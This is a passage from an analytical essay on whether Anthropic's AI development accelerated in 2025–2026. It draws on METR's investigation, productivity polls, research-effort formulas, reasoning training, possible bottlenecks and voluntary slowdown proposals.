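These dates give a cadence but not a windup time, because they do not show when work on each model began. If each model had taken nine months from decision to completion, Anthropic would have had about six in development at once, all sharing its chips.

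Some of the models may not have needed their own pretraining run. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates in METR's graph as models that Anthropic released, and inferred that each shares its pretraining with a public model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, which equals about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year for Anthropic's models. If the inference is right, Anthropic completed three models in four months with fewer than three full pretraining runs. OpenAI similarly built several reasoning models without a larger base run.

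The unreleased models also show why public release dates are a poor measure of a laboratory's pace. METR placed these models on the timeline by when most Anthropic employees could use them.

### What sped up if training compute did not

An index like this tends to rise by a similar number of points each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. If compute grows 4-fold every year, that growth adds about the same number of points every year. Growth in compute can therefore explain much of Anthropic's progress, but not why the progress became faster.

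The other sources of progress must also have sped up more than the index. Suppose that growth in training compute supplied half of the earlier yearly gain and still supplies the same number of points each year. For the yearly gain to be 1.9 times what it was, the other sources must now supply 1.4 times the old total, up from 0.5 times. Progress from better algorithms, data and training methods would then be 2.8 times as fast as before.

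METR had considered a marked speedup unlikely, because good ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute (reasoning from the part of its report translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). After seeing the internal evidence, most of the team came to believe progress had sped up, though some disagreement remained.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup as of October 2026. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR called its estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no shared view of how much AI had contributed. One of the researchers METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the most important factor. dprkay quotes another who also favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic had redacted that explanation.

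### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Timing is another reason for caution, because a model that researchers first used in the autumn could have done little to improve models that finished training by October. If AI help leads to a better pretraining method, the benefit appears only after experiments and another training run. dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements take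 3 to 6 months longer to show up than post-training improvements.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the figure that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good as code from before 2025 and no longer than it needs to be. Kwa presented it as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

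The comments on Kwa's note explain how a researcher's other work limits the gain from faster coding. Suppose that coding once took half of a researcher's time, and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the result. Even instant coding would then only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill all of the researcher's time. An 8-fold increase means that coding used to take at least seven eighths of the time, that researchers now do less other work for each line of code, or that much of the new code is less useful. In the last case, research has sped up much less than coding.

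Even if each researcher gets twice as much done, the laboratory as a whole may speed up less than twofold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4-fold speedup of labor as help worth as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The piece considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

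Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes a formula from that work to connect labor with the pace of software progress, meaning progress from better algorithms and methods:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the standard formula for research effort with a σ of 1. Whitfill and Wu's data could neither confirm nor rule out that value. The next table applies the formula to cases where labor rises above its previous trend and research compute does not. The last column again assumes that growth in training compute supplied half of the earlier progress and continues at the same rate.

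| Research labor, relative to trend | Pace of software progress | Pace of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 times | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.5 times |

Doubling labor would speed up overall progress by only about 20 percent, so Kwa's lower limit is compatible with a much smaller speedup than METR found. The staff's estimate for Mythos 5, about 6-fold, gives a 1.8-fold speedup, close to METR's result. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the polls are unreliable and σ and the half-share are assumptions.

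Interviews help explain the gap between individual and overall gains. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra experiments still need chips, and some will produce nothing useful.

### Whether more research compute explains the speedup

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a laboratory also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If research labor and experiment compute increased in proportion, the formula implies that labor would account for only 55 percent of the software speedup, measured on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by the 80 percent that METR credits to AI gives 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share of the speedup is below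 half.

The argument is plausible, since Anthropic's spending on compute rose very quickly in 2026. But much of the new capacity served customers, and total spending doesn't show how much experiment compute rose above its earlier trend. The answer also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the purchase. The chips were still necessary, though, so a laboratory with the same AI and a fixed stock of chips would have sped up less. For this reason, Tadepalli thinks the evidence favors regulations that limit research compute.

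### A delayed effect of reasoning training

Anthropic's speedup may also have begun with reasoning models, the change that made OpenAI's models improve faster in 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress in general had sped up. It fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speedup, which reasoning models apparently caused.

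nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another series of comments on LessWrong, pointed out that the speedup in 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. The scores of its models began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's continued on their earlier trend until late 2025. Then Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar amount, and OpenAI did so before AI agents were good enough to help much with research. On this view, Anthropic may simply have taken longer to get the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training.

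METR's conclusions are partly compatible with this. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. But if the scores have followed one straight line since October 2025, the contribution of the other factors must have shrunk as AI's grew. That could happen if the easiest gains from reasoning training ran out just as AI help became more useful, but that would be a convenient coincidence. METR may have seen evidence that resolves the question, but outsiders cannot check it.

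If reasoning training caused most of the speedup, progress should slow as reinforcement learning reaches the limits of the training budget. If help from AI caused most of it, progress could speed up further as the models improve, unless another bottleneck appears.

### Possible bottlenecks in the next 12 months

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence from inside a frontier laboratory about what lengthens the windup. It suggests that Anthropic had enough ideas and computers to keep developing better models through the autumn of 2027.

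The finding that no bottleneck would prevent progress deserves less confidence than the estimate of recent progress. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and warned that it might have missed important ones. Anthropic redacted most of the details. Even if the finding is right, progress may not keep accelerating, because training runs and experiments still take time.

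Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. They also described early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic is therefore still some distance from Davidson's starting point.

### Slowing down by choice

A laboratory can also choose to develop models more slowly. On September 12, during METR's investigation, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

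Competition makes it difficult for one company to slow down alone. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. It argued that otherwise a pause would only change which company was ahead.

The effect of a slowdown depends on the stage where it happens. Delaying a release mainly affects customers, while pausing training, as OpenAI did for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, delays the model itself. If a laboratory starts no new projects but finishes those already under way, new models keep appearing for a while. If its windup time is 18 months and it had been starting a project every 6 months, it would finish three more models over the next year and a half. METR's investigation ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's appeal, so its figures could hardly have shown whether Anthropic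 had slowed down.

Safety rules that depend on the pace of research face a similar delay. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published almost four months after July 15, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on that date was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

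Companies that agree to slow down would need a way to check on one another. McCandlish said Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company as part of its effort to control the pace of frontier development. Evaluators would need to see which training runs and experiments the company had started, because benchmark scores alone would not be enough to confirm a slowdown. If Anthropic cut its pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.5 times, it would still be within the range that METR already considers plausible.
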